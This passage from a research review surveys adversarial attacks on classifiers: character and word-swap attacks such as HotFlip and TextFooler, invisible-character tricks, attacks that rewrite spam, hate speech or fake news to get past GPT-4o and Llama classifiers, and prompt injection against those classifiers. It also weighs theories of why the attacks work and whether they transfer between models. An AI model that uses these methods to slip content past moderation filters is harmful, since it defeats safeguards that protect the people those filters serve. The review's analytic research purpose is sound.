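
The attack would choose "mooP". One backward pass supplies the gradients for every character at every position, so the program can rank all swaps at once. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, testing each swap separately would mean running the classifier 13,800 times. The program treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of swaps, because either one shifts the remaining letters of the word by one place.

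These estimates can be wrong because a swap is a jump, so the program recomputes the gradient after each swap before choosing the next. It also uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising versions of the text at each step. This lets it find combinations of swaps that it would miss if it kept only the best version.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that sorts news reports into four topics. The attack could change at most 10% of the characters and had to turn each altered word into one outside the classifier's vocabulary, so that it would look like a misspelling and not a different word. It succeeded on more than 90% of the reports, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When the required confidence was 50%, it changed about 4% of the characters on average. In one report on the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the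 network from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech".

The researchers also asked people to sort 600 reports, half of them altered. The participants' median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered reports. Readers can see these changes but are barely misled by them, so the changes are reasonable counterparts to adversarial images. They fool the network partly because it builds its representation of each word from the letters. Changing "local" to "loral" moved the word's representation close to those of "moral" and "coral".

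Whole words were much harder to swap. In attacking a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech, and they left common words such as "the" alone. With one or two swaps per review, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. One replaced "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review, where the stronger word misled the classifier but would not mislead a reader. More swaps might have fooled the classifier more often, but with a greater risk of changing the review's meaning.

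### How TextFooler replaces words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known word substitution attack. TextFooler is designed for an attacker who sees only the classifier's labels and confidence scores, so it has no gradient to use. It finds the important words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls.

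Here is an invented review of 20 words: "The plot is dull and the acting is weak but the music was lovely and my kids stayed awake throughout." Suppose a classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.90. Deleting four of the words gives these results:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| weak | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
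| lovely | 0.94 | −0.04 |

TextFooler starts with "dull", the most important word, and tries its synonyms. If none changes the label, it keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, perhaps "dry" at 0.58, and moves on to "weak". If "thin" now gives 0.46 and "soft" gives 0.41, either would change the label to positive. TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence closer to the original, even if the other lowers the confidence more.

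If each word has eight synonyms, this attack takes 37 queries: one for the original review, 20 for the deletions and 16 for the synonyms. Trying every synonym of every word would take only 181 queries, while the review has 9²⁰ possible versions. TextFooler saves queries by fixing the order at the start and visiting each word once, although a word's importance may change when the words around it are replaced.

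TextFooler uses three checks meant to preserve the meaning. It takes up to 50 candidates whose embeddings are close to the original word's. Other researchers had adjusted these embeddings to bring synonyms together. It then discards candidates that are a different part of speech. Finally, a separate model turns the old and new sentences into vectors, and the attack rejects the replacement if the vectors are too far apart.

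Jin and colleagues tested the attack on BERT, a Transformer trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to each task. They used 1,000 texts from each collection:

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
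| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The 166 queries for short reviews are close to the 181 in the invented example, but partly by chance, because the real attack considered more synonyms, skipped very common words, and stopped as soon as the label changed. Older networks were easier to fool than BERT. The attack reduced an LSTM's accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8% to 0.3%.

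These results made text classifiers look almost as fragile as image classifiers. However, even the smallest share of words changed in the table, 6.1% of a long review, is about 13 words, all of them visible to a reader.

### Whether the changed text keeps its meaning

Jin and colleagues had asked two people to rate whether the altered sentences were similar to the originals, and concluded that TextFooler preserved meaning. Morris and colleagues objected that two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the message. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They had proposed 4, the point at which people agree on average, as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

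Some of the altered texts were clearly invalid. TextFooler changed a description of a film from "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative. A reader who understood the new sentence would probably also call it negative, so the attack had probably changed the correct label rather than caused an error. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more mistakes in the altered text than in the original.

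Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search with stricter limits. They raised the required similarity between words and between sentences to levels that matched people's judgments, and they rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. People found the new examples closer in meaning to the originals and less noticeable. In one example, changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's label from negative to positive for a review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack.

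Reported success rates therefore depend heavily on how strictly an attack defines a synonym. TextFooler had seemed stronger than GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits, GeneticAttack's search worked better. TextFooler's own limit is uncertain, because Jin and colleagues give the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.

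*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) later found the same fault in other attacks. It examined four common ways of generating replacement words and found that a large fraction of the replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. One cause is that attacks using WordNet ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. "Light" has some synonyms that suit a lamp and others that suit a suitcase, so an attack that pools them can produce nonsense.

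Choosing replacements that fit the surrounding words improves these attacks. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% with at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler. It also acknowledges that some of the candidate words are not synonyms. A word can fit a sentence and still reverse its meaning, as "terrible" does in place of "wonderful", so better grammar doesn't settle whether the attacks preserve meaning.

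The drop to under 20% shows that most of the original successes were not evidence of the kind of weakness found in image classifiers. Word substitution is much less reliable than pixel changes when attackers have to keep the meaning and grammar intact. The texts that withstood the attack may still be vulnerable, though, because strict limits also exclude some harmless changes, and TextFooler's search can miss examples that a better search would find. A spammer with many messages to choose from may also need only a few that work.

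### Changes that leave the visible text alone

Another reply to the objection about meaning is that an attacker can keep the visible text the same and change only the characters the computer stores. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart look identical in most fonts but have different Unicode numbers, 97 and 1072. A zero-width space also has its own number but takes up no room on the screen. If an attacker inserts one into "free", a reader still sees "free", but the classifier may receive an unfamiliar word or several fragments.

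Swapping letters for look-alikes or inserting invisible characters would meet the definition of an adversarial example at least as well as adding faint noise to a photograph, since the visible text doesn't change at all. But this kind of change exploits the step that turns text into symbols, and may reveal little about what the network has learned. Software that replaces look-alike letters and removes invisible characters before classification would undo it completely, whereas no similar clean-up restores an altered photograph exactly.

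Small but visible marks can also greatly reduce a text classifier's accuracy. Written Arabic usually omits diacritics, the small signs above or below letters that indicate vowels and pronunciation. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) added diacritics to tweets and tested five models that classify tweets as positive or negative. The accuracy of some models fell by 92%. Their review of earlier attacks includes one from 2021 that replaced Arabic letters with similar-looking ones.

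The 92% figure needs caution because the tweets used to adapt the models to the task contained no diacritics. The models may have failed because the symbols were new to them, not because the changes were particularly harmful. The attack inserted diacritics without checking which characters mattered to the model, which makes it more like unfamiliar noise than a gradient attack. Diacritics can also change what an Arabic word means, as Alajmi and colleagues acknowledge, so the attack may have altered the meaning of the text. In the same study, altering conjunctions reduced accuracy by up to 58%, and paraphrasing whole sentences reduced it by 76% on average.

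### Digits and spam compared

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, put an image classifier and a text classifier side by side. They presented the study as an educational exercise that others can repeat, not as a new method. The image classifier was a small network with two layers of filters, trained on MNIST digits. They attacked all 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent:

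| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Accuracy, projected gradient descent | Accuracy, fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 97.58% | 97.67% |
| 0.05 | 93.90% | 95.03% |
| 0.10 | 75.14% | 84.62% |
| 0.15 | 32.47% | 60.20% |
| 0.20 | 6.02% | 27.89% |
| 0.30 | 0.41% | 1.72% |

In one case, a single gradient step at ε = 0.15 made the network classify a 7 as a 1 with 71% confidence, though it had recognized the original image with 99.9% confidence. Projected gradient descent at the same budget left accuracy between 32.36% and 32.54% across five random starting points. Rounding the attacked pixels to 16 grey levels raised accuracy from 32.47% to only 46.56%.

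The attack may not have reached its full strength. It took 20 steps of 0.01, so a pixel could move by at most 0.20 from its random starting point. At ε = 0.15 the permitted range is 0.30 wide, so a pixel that started near one end could not reach the other.

For the text classifier, Hummel and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to separate spam from ordinary text messages, known as ham. It labelled 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly and caught 66 of the 71 spam messages. They then took a small set of spam messages and, in each one, replaced a few letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", added stray spaces, and finally appended a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The spam scores mostly stayed high, and no message went from spam to ham.

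Hummel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of input. Their experiment can't establish this, because they searched for the most damaging change to each digit but fixed the changes to the messages in advance. The image attack computed a gradient up to 20 times per digit and used it to adjust every pixel. The text changes used no information about the classifier, so they are closer to random noise, which did far less harm than optimized changes in Szegedy and colleagues' tests on digits. Hummel and colleagues themselves describe the text changes as "non-optimized" and caution that the result doesn't show that spam filters of this kind are generally robust.

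Lowd and Meek had found the same contrast within text alone. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, while adding words chosen by testing the filter got half of the blocked spam through. Adding the phrase "Thanks for your time" is a version of their attack that uses four untested words against a different kind of filter.

The scores for one spam message suggest that DistilBERT was sensitive to small changes. The filter missed the original message, giving it a spam score near 0. Replacing a few characters raised the score to nearly 1, so the filter caught it, and a program that restored normal spelling brought the score back to nearly 0. This change would not help a spammer, but someone searching for harmful changes might find one that lowers a spam score by as much.

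A fair comparison would use a search in both attacks, for instance by running TextFooler or a gradient-guided character attack on the spam filter, and would count how often people still recognized the result as the same message. It could instead apply fixed noise in both cases. Either way, it would need many more messages than the few that Hummel and colleagues displayed.

### Large language models as classifiers

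Large language models can classify text without being trained for the task. A user can ask whether a message is spam, and the model answers in words. Companies can use such models to filter hate speech or fake news, so it matters whether they resist attacks better than BERT did.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that the TextFooler attack succeeded against BERT in 45 of 48 attempts, reducing its accuracy from 48% to 3%, while attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5 never succeeded. But BERT's original accuracy of 48% on a task with two labels is no better than guessing, so it had probably not learned the task properly. RoBERTa's perfect score comes from only seven attempts, and an attack that normally works 35% of the time would fail seven times in a row about once in twenty tries. These figures are too weak to show that any of the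 models is robust.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in a larger study, *From Insight to Exploit*. They attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024 and since overtaken by newer models. Word substitution attacks such as TextFooler need confidence scores, which Sultana and colleagues say modern language models don't expose. Their method needs only the label and uses language models to write the attack.

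In its main version, one model explains why the target gave a message its label, for example because the message offers a prize and demands an urgent reply. A second model turns that explanation into instructions for disguising those features, and a third rewrites the message. Another model scores how similar the rewrite is to the original. If the target still gives the correct label, or if the similarity is too low, the models try again, for up to eight rounds. Sultana and colleagues compared this guided rewriting with an earlier method that makes typos, swaps synonyms and paraphrases according to fixed instructions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on messages the target had first classified correctly:

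| Task | Guided rewriting, Llama | Guided rewriting, GPT-4o | Fixed instructions, Llama | Fixed instructions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5 | 51.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Spam, second collection | 61.3 | 47.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate speech | 98.9 | 96.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 86.0 | 75.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake news | 100 | 65.5 | 0 | 1.2 |

A simpler version, in which one model receives standard feedback and selects the changes itself, succeeded in 25% to 92% of attempts on GPT-4o. It cost about 1.5 cents per message, compared with 7 cents for the main version. The researchers also tried prompt injection, which adds an instruction to the message to make the model ignore its task. This worked on 38% to 100% of messages with Llama but on fewer than 6% with GPT-4o. People can easily spot injected instructions, which are a different kind of attack from a small change in wording.

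The gap between guided and fixed changes fits the spam results from 2005 and helps explain why Hummel and colleagues saw no flips. This gap doesn't show that small edits can fool large language models, because guided rewriting can replace most of a message. A study that searched as carefully for the one or two most harmful words would be a closer counterpart to an image attack.

The dispute about meaning also applies to rewriting, and is more serious there. Sultana and colleagues inspected their examples and found that hateful and toxic messages had often become less aggressive. If a rewrite removes the abuse, a model that no longer labels it hate speech may be right, as BERT was about the sappy motorbike. Rewriting added invented scenarios to some fake news items, which still received high similarity scores. Llama's similarity scores were especially unreliable, and short fragments sometimes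 counted as close matches for whole messages. A success rate of 97% or 99% on hate speech therefore probably includes rewrites that people would also label differently.

The spam rewrites often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues note that a spammer could put the real details back before sending the message. But the classifier may use those details to recognize spam, so it might catch the finished message.

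## Whether one explanation fits all four domains

To cover all four domains, the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed has to hold for each kind of input. It implies that a deliberate change does more harm than random noise of the same size, by an amount that depends on the input.

### How small changes add up

A linear model's score is the weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score rises by w·η, whatever the original input was. Moving every number by ε in the direction that its weight favours gives the largest rise:

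ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Random noise of the same size adds or subtracts ε by coin toss. Its effects average out to zero, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is

ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If all n weights have the same size m, the attack raises the score by εmn, while noise typically shifts it by only εm√n. The attack is stronger by a factor of √n:

| Input | Numbers the attacker can change | Advantage over noise (√n) |
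|---|---|---|
| Pen path of 50 points | 100 | 10 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 |
| One second of audio | 16,000 | 126 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 |

This roughly agrees with Szegedy and colleagues' result that about half of the digits were still classified correctly under noise sixteen times larger than the attack. Real weights are unequal, which reduces the attack's advantage over noise. In the extreme case, where one weight is larger than all the others combined, noise does nearly as much damage as an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a truly linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. The sign method gives the exact best attack on such a classifier, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

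However, the factor of √n compares an attack with random noise, so it doesn't mean that longer inputs are easier to attack. Suppose a program replaces each pixel in an image with four copies and divides the pixel's weight in the linear model equally among them. The input is now four times as long, but the best attack changes the model's output by exactly as much as before. The attack's advantage over noise doubles only because averaging over more pixels halves the noise's effect.

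Real networks seem to become easier to attack as image resolution increases. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks on the same pictures shrunk to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. They report that attacks needed smaller changes per pixel at higher resolutions, with and without defenses. For pictures of vegetable seeds, they tested a classifier built on CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions. From the smallest size to the largest, the mean squared change that fooled it on 90% of images fell to a tenth of its value, so the typical change per pixel fell to about a third.

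Copying pixels would have left that figure unchanged. But the CLIP classifier rescales every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, so rescaling may account for part of the fall. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the general trend comes from the data and the geometry of large inputs or from how people design networks.

### Why the sum does not carry over to word swaps

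The calculation assumes that the attacker can change every number slightly and independently. In Papernot and colleagues' classifier, a 71-word review enters the network as 9,088 numbers, for which √n would be 95. But an attacker who replaces four words changes only 512 of those numbers. For each replacement word, the attacker must also take all 128 numbers of its embedding, including those that move the score the wrong way.

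HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the gain from each swap, so it relies on the same linear approximation as the sign method, but it adds up a few large terms instead of thousands of tiny ones. Suppose each word has eight possible replacements, whose effects on the score are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of the eight gains 1.4 on average, so four well-chosen swaps gain about 5.7. Four random swaps typically shift the score by 2. The attacker's swaps therefore move the score about 2.8 times as far as random ones, or about twice that if the attacker can also pick the best four positions in a 100-word text.

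Either figure is far below the 28 for a digit. A text attack therefore depends on single words with a large effect, such as the one that supplied 63% of the weight needed to fool Lowd and Meek's spam filter. The classifier may still be nearly linear, as that filter's scoring was, but the attacker can't combine changes too small to notice into a large effect.

### One gradient step on speech

Sound allows many tiny changes, but a single gradient step failed to produce the phrases Carlini and Wagner wanted. They measured the loss for a target phrase along two straight lines starting from the same recording. One line led to an adversarial example they had already found with many gradient steps. The other went equally far in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method.

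Close to the recording, the loss fell faster along the sign direction. But it soon levelled off there, while along the other direction it eventually fell below 10, the level at which the recognizer produced the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner concluded that linearity does not hold for audio.

But a perfectly linear model can produce the same pattern, because a target phrase makes demands on many frames at once and these demands can conflict. Suppose a target needs a positive score in each of two frames, and the attacker can change two sound samples by a and b:

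score in frame 1 = −1 + 3a + b

score in frame 2 = −1 − 2a + 2b

Let the loss for each frame be log(1 + e^(−score)), a common training loss. At the start, raising either sample lowers the total loss, so the sign method raises both by the same amount:

| Change | a | b | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2.63 |
| Sign step of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1.63 |
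| Sign step of 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.36 |
| Sign step of 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | −1 | 1.31 |
| Mixed change | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.87 |

The loss falls and then stalls because the sign step never improves frame 2. The mixed change works for both frames and is no larger than a sign step of 1. A multi-step attack can find such a change because it recomputes the gradient once frame 1 has the right answer, and can then focus on frame 2.

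The speech experiment therefore shows only that a single gradient step is not enough to force a chosen phrase. It doesn't show whether the step failed because the network is non-linear, as Carlini and Wagner believe, or because one step had to meet too many conflicting requirements to produce the phrase. Conflicting requirements would also explain why one step was enough for an untargeted attack, which only has to cause an error somewhere in the transcript.

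Making an image classifier output a specific wrong label is only slightly harder than making it output any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a small gap between these targeted and untargeted attacks, and it narrowed as resolution rose. However, their classifiers had 10 to 30 possible labels, and forcing one of those is much easier than forcing a specific sentence.

A better test would measure how straight the network's response is in the direction of the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) did this for image networks whose response consists of straight pieces joined at bends. The original image and its attacked version lay on different pieces, and there were more bends in the sign direction than in a random one. According to the paper, this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

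That conclusion seems too strong, since a line with many slight bends can still climb almost steadily. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a digit network's scores along the sign direction, they saw long, nearly straight stretches. But the bends do make it hard to argue that image networks are linear and speech networks are not. When Tamura and colleagues attacked a surrogate model with pen paths, repeated steps also did far more damage than a single step.

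### Robust and non-robust features

The linear explanation may be right about how small changes add up, but it doesn't account for why training gives weight to patterns that people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns are real evidence about the label. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person can see it.

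They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to be high for one class and low for the other. The feature is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has changed every input, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Here are invented values for telling cats from dogs:

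| Feature | Average of y·f(x) | After the worst permitted change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ears | 0.6 | 0.5 | Useful and robust |
| Very fine texture | 0.5 | −0.3 | Useful but non-robust |
| Brightness of the background | 0.0 | −0.2 | Not useful |

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information by building a training set that looks wrongly labelled. For each training image, they chose a new class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and gave the image the new label. A picture that people still see as a dog might be labelled "cat".

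They trained a new network on these images and labels alone, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. In one version they chose each new class at random. In a second version they used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat, for example. These are the accuracies on the unaltered test images:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
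| Attacked images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Every label contradicted what a person would see, so the network could have learned the correct classes only from something in the perturbations. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs cats and do worse than guessing on the real test set. The fixed rule also answers an objection to the random-class version, where the perturbations may have contained a little robust information about the new class. Gabriel Goh, whose analysis Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that a network could gain a small amount of accuracy from that information. Under the fixed rule, learning from the visible shapes would tend to lower accuracy instead.

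They also ran roughly the reverse experiment. Starting from unrelated pictures, they adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network represented each picture the same way it represented a training image. They meant to keep only the features that a robust network uses. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the new pictures had good accuracy and some resistance to attack, so at least part of the vulnerability comes from the training data.

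The feature explanation is compatible with the linear one. Non-robust features may determine the direction of the weights, and tiny changes to the pixels in that direction are effective because their effects add up over many pixels.

Neither account covers every adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but contain nothing a new network can learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and separates them from attacks that use non-robust features. So even within image classification, similar-looking failures can have different causes.

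### Features in speech and text

The definition of a feature requires only a label and a set of permitted changes, so it applies to spam filters as well as image classifiers. In Dalvi and colleagues' example, the word "syllabus" is a useful sign of legitimate mail, but a spammer can add it to any advertisement, so it is non-robust if the permitted changes include adding words.

In images, non-robust features are patterns that people don't notice, but in text they may be ordinary words that a reader weighs differently from the classifier, so the same definition covers two rather different weaknesses. Anyone can read the word "syllabus", for example, and see why it suggests ordinary mail.

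Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the relabelling experiment on speech or text. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) adds a layer after BERT that restricts how much information passes through, on the assumption that this filters out non-robust features. Accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler rose from 2.7% to 37.1%. The result fits the assumption, but discarding information could also help for other reasons, and the experiment doesn't show that the discarded features predict the labels of ordinary text.

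Repeating the experiment on text would require replacing words in positive reviews until a classifier's output changed to negative, labeling the altered reviews negative, training a new classifier on them, and testing it on ordinary reviews. But the replacement words might really be negative. A classifier trained on TextFooler's "sappy motorbike" could learn correctly that "sappy" is a criticism. The experiment would work only with replacements that people had confirmed to be neutral, and Morris and colleagues found that attacks limited to such replacements rarely succeed.

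Speech avoids that problem because an attacker can add sounds that listeners don't notice. Researchers could label each altered recording with the attacker's phrase, train a new recognizer on these recordings, and measure its word error rate on normal speech. A low rate would be strong evidence that speech also has non-robust features. A high rate would be harder to interpret, since it might only reflect the difficulty of learning to transcribe whole sentences from faint sounds.

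### Overlapping features inside the network

Since 2025, several papers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A network may have to represent many more features than a layer has values. It can do so through superposition, by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two values has room for only two directions at right angles. It can hold three features in directions 120 degrees apart, but switching on one then lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength.

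This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active together, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1 and an attacker raises each by 0.05, the target's reading rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25. This is the same sum as in the linear explanation, with features inside the network in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 values. They increased superposition by making the features rarer in the data, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they relied on indirect signs. For example, a many-step attack raised the average number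 of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. They acknowledge that they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. For small networks, they used the overlaps between features to calculate the most damaging change to an input, then compared its direction with that of the change found by projected gradient descent. The two directions had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical, while random changes had a similarity of 0. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

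Superposition and non-robust features may be part of the same explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses artificial data in which the researchers decided in advance which features were robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, so it had fewer features to store and they overlapped less. This weakens one of Gorton and Lewis' arguments, because adversarial training could reduce superposition as a side effect even if superposition didn't cause the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis' toy networks with rarer features are better evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, because in those experiments they changed superposition first.

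One reason to expect superposition outside images, which Stevinson and colleagues point out, is that the language model Llama 3 8B represents text with 4,096 values at each position but chooses its next word piece from more than 128,000. But they tested attacks only on artificial data and images. Someone attacking a text model would also have to find real words that activate the interfering features, so a language model could have heavy superposition that no acceptable word swap can exploit.

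### The geometry of large inputs

Another line of theory starts with the input space instead of the network. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the space. If images were spread fairly evenly over all possible pixel values, nearly every image would therefore be close to one with a different label, however the network worked. The same reasoning could apply to any long input, including sound.

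Real photographs aren't spread that way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in a box and found that its volume was about e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in the image. For the vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. One well-known theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the mean squared change, multiplied by π, is larger than about λ. Typical attacks have a mean squared change of at most 0.0001, so the product is at most about 0.0003, far below λ. The theorem can't explain the attacks on these images, and it would need similar checks before anyone applied it to speech.

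In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured which images a network accepts as members of a class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. The results usually still looked like noise. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, the accepted images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. If the images accepted as cats fill nearly all of image space, a picture of a dog can't be far from one of them.

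Across 18 networks, the regions of inputs that a network accepted as a given class had fewer dimensions when the network was more resistant to attack. The method itself partly produces this correlation. If a vulnerable network needs only a tiny change to accept noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. The high number of dimensions is then more a result of the vulnerability than an explanation for it. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that language models also accept huge numbers of gibberish sequences, but leave the measurement to future work.

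### Counting inputs against outputs

Most of these accounts concern models that return a single label. For longer outputs, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) relates vulnerability to the number of dimensions the attacker controls compared with the number in the output. A language model with 50,000 possible word pieces can produce 50,000 different one-piece outputs and 2.5 billion different two-piece outputs. A small change is less likely to succeed when the attacker wants to dictate more of the output.

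The speech results fit this pattern, since Carlini and Wagner needed more distortion for longer phrases. They still succeeded, because each second of audio contains 16,000 numbers they could adjust.

With a text classifier, by contrast, the attacker may only need to switch the output between two labels, but has few possible changes to choose from. If four chosen words can each be kept or replaced with one of eight synonyms, there are only 6,561 versions of the text.

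## Whether an input crafted against one model fools another

An attacker who wants to fool a bank's check reader or a phone's voice assistant rarely knows the model's parameters. Balkanski and colleagues' attack on bank software didn't need them, but it used thousands of queries per check, which a company could notice and block. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the input on a surrogate model, without querying the target, and then sends it to the target once.

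If all models share one weakness, this should often work, because models trained for the same task learn similar functions. They don't have to be very similar. Suppose two linear models each have n weights of size m, and a share p of the weights have the same sign in both. An attack that uses the sign method on the first model raises the second model's score by

ε · m · n · (2p − 1)

If the signs agree between the two models for 60% of the 784 pixels in a digit, the second model's score rises by a fifth of the full amount, which is still 5.6 times the typical effect of random noise. A targeted attack needs more agreement, because the second model has to make one particular mistake.

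### Transfer between image classifiers

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared dozens of published attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 photographs and a cap of 16 levels out of 255 per pixel, and crafted most of the attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The last column of this table averages their results for seven other ordinary classifiers, four of which use Transformer designs:

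| Attack | Goal | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on seven unseen classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Any wrong label | 49% | 29% |
| Ten gradient steps | Any wrong label | 100% | 20% |
| Ten steps with momentum | Any wrong label | 100% | 34% |
| OPS | Any wrong label | 100% | 96% |
| SU | A chosen label | 100% | 5% |
| L2T | A chosen label | 100% | 78% |

Taking ten steps instead of one made the attack much stronger on ResNet-50 but weaker on the other classifiers, because the extra steps exploited details of that one network. Momentum reduces this problem by keeping part of the direction of earlier steps. OPS and L2T combine gradients from many randomly varied versions of the image or the model. A change that works under all these variations is less likely to depend on the details of one network.

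Transfer between image classifiers therefore became reliable only after researchers designed attacks for it, and forcing a chosen label is still harder than causing an error. Wang and colleagues report lower averages for the best attacks, 91.2% untargeted and 56.6% targeted, because they also count five defended systems. L2T forced the chosen label on an adversarially trained classifier only 0.2% of the time, while the targeted version of OPS did so 45% of the time.

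### Six factors that limit transfer in speech

In the 2020 survey led by Hadi Abdullah, optimized attacks on speech almost never transferred, even between two copies of one system. To find out why, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed one part of a recognizer at a time in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022). They started with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They then built a much smaller recognizer, with about 250,000 parameters, for one-second recordings of the spoken digits one to nine.

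They trained five copies with identical settings and crafted 4,050 altered recordings. Each made one copy output a chosen wrong digit with more than 99% confidence. They then gave the recordings to the other four copies and counted a success only if a copy output the same chosen digit. This happened 42% of the time. The table shows how the rate changed when they altered each of six factors and retrained the recognizers:

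| Factor | Change to the recognizer | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42% |
| Input type | Images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Preprocessing | Trainable layers instead of fixed formulas | 60% |
| Recurrent network | A convolutional layer in its place | 88% |
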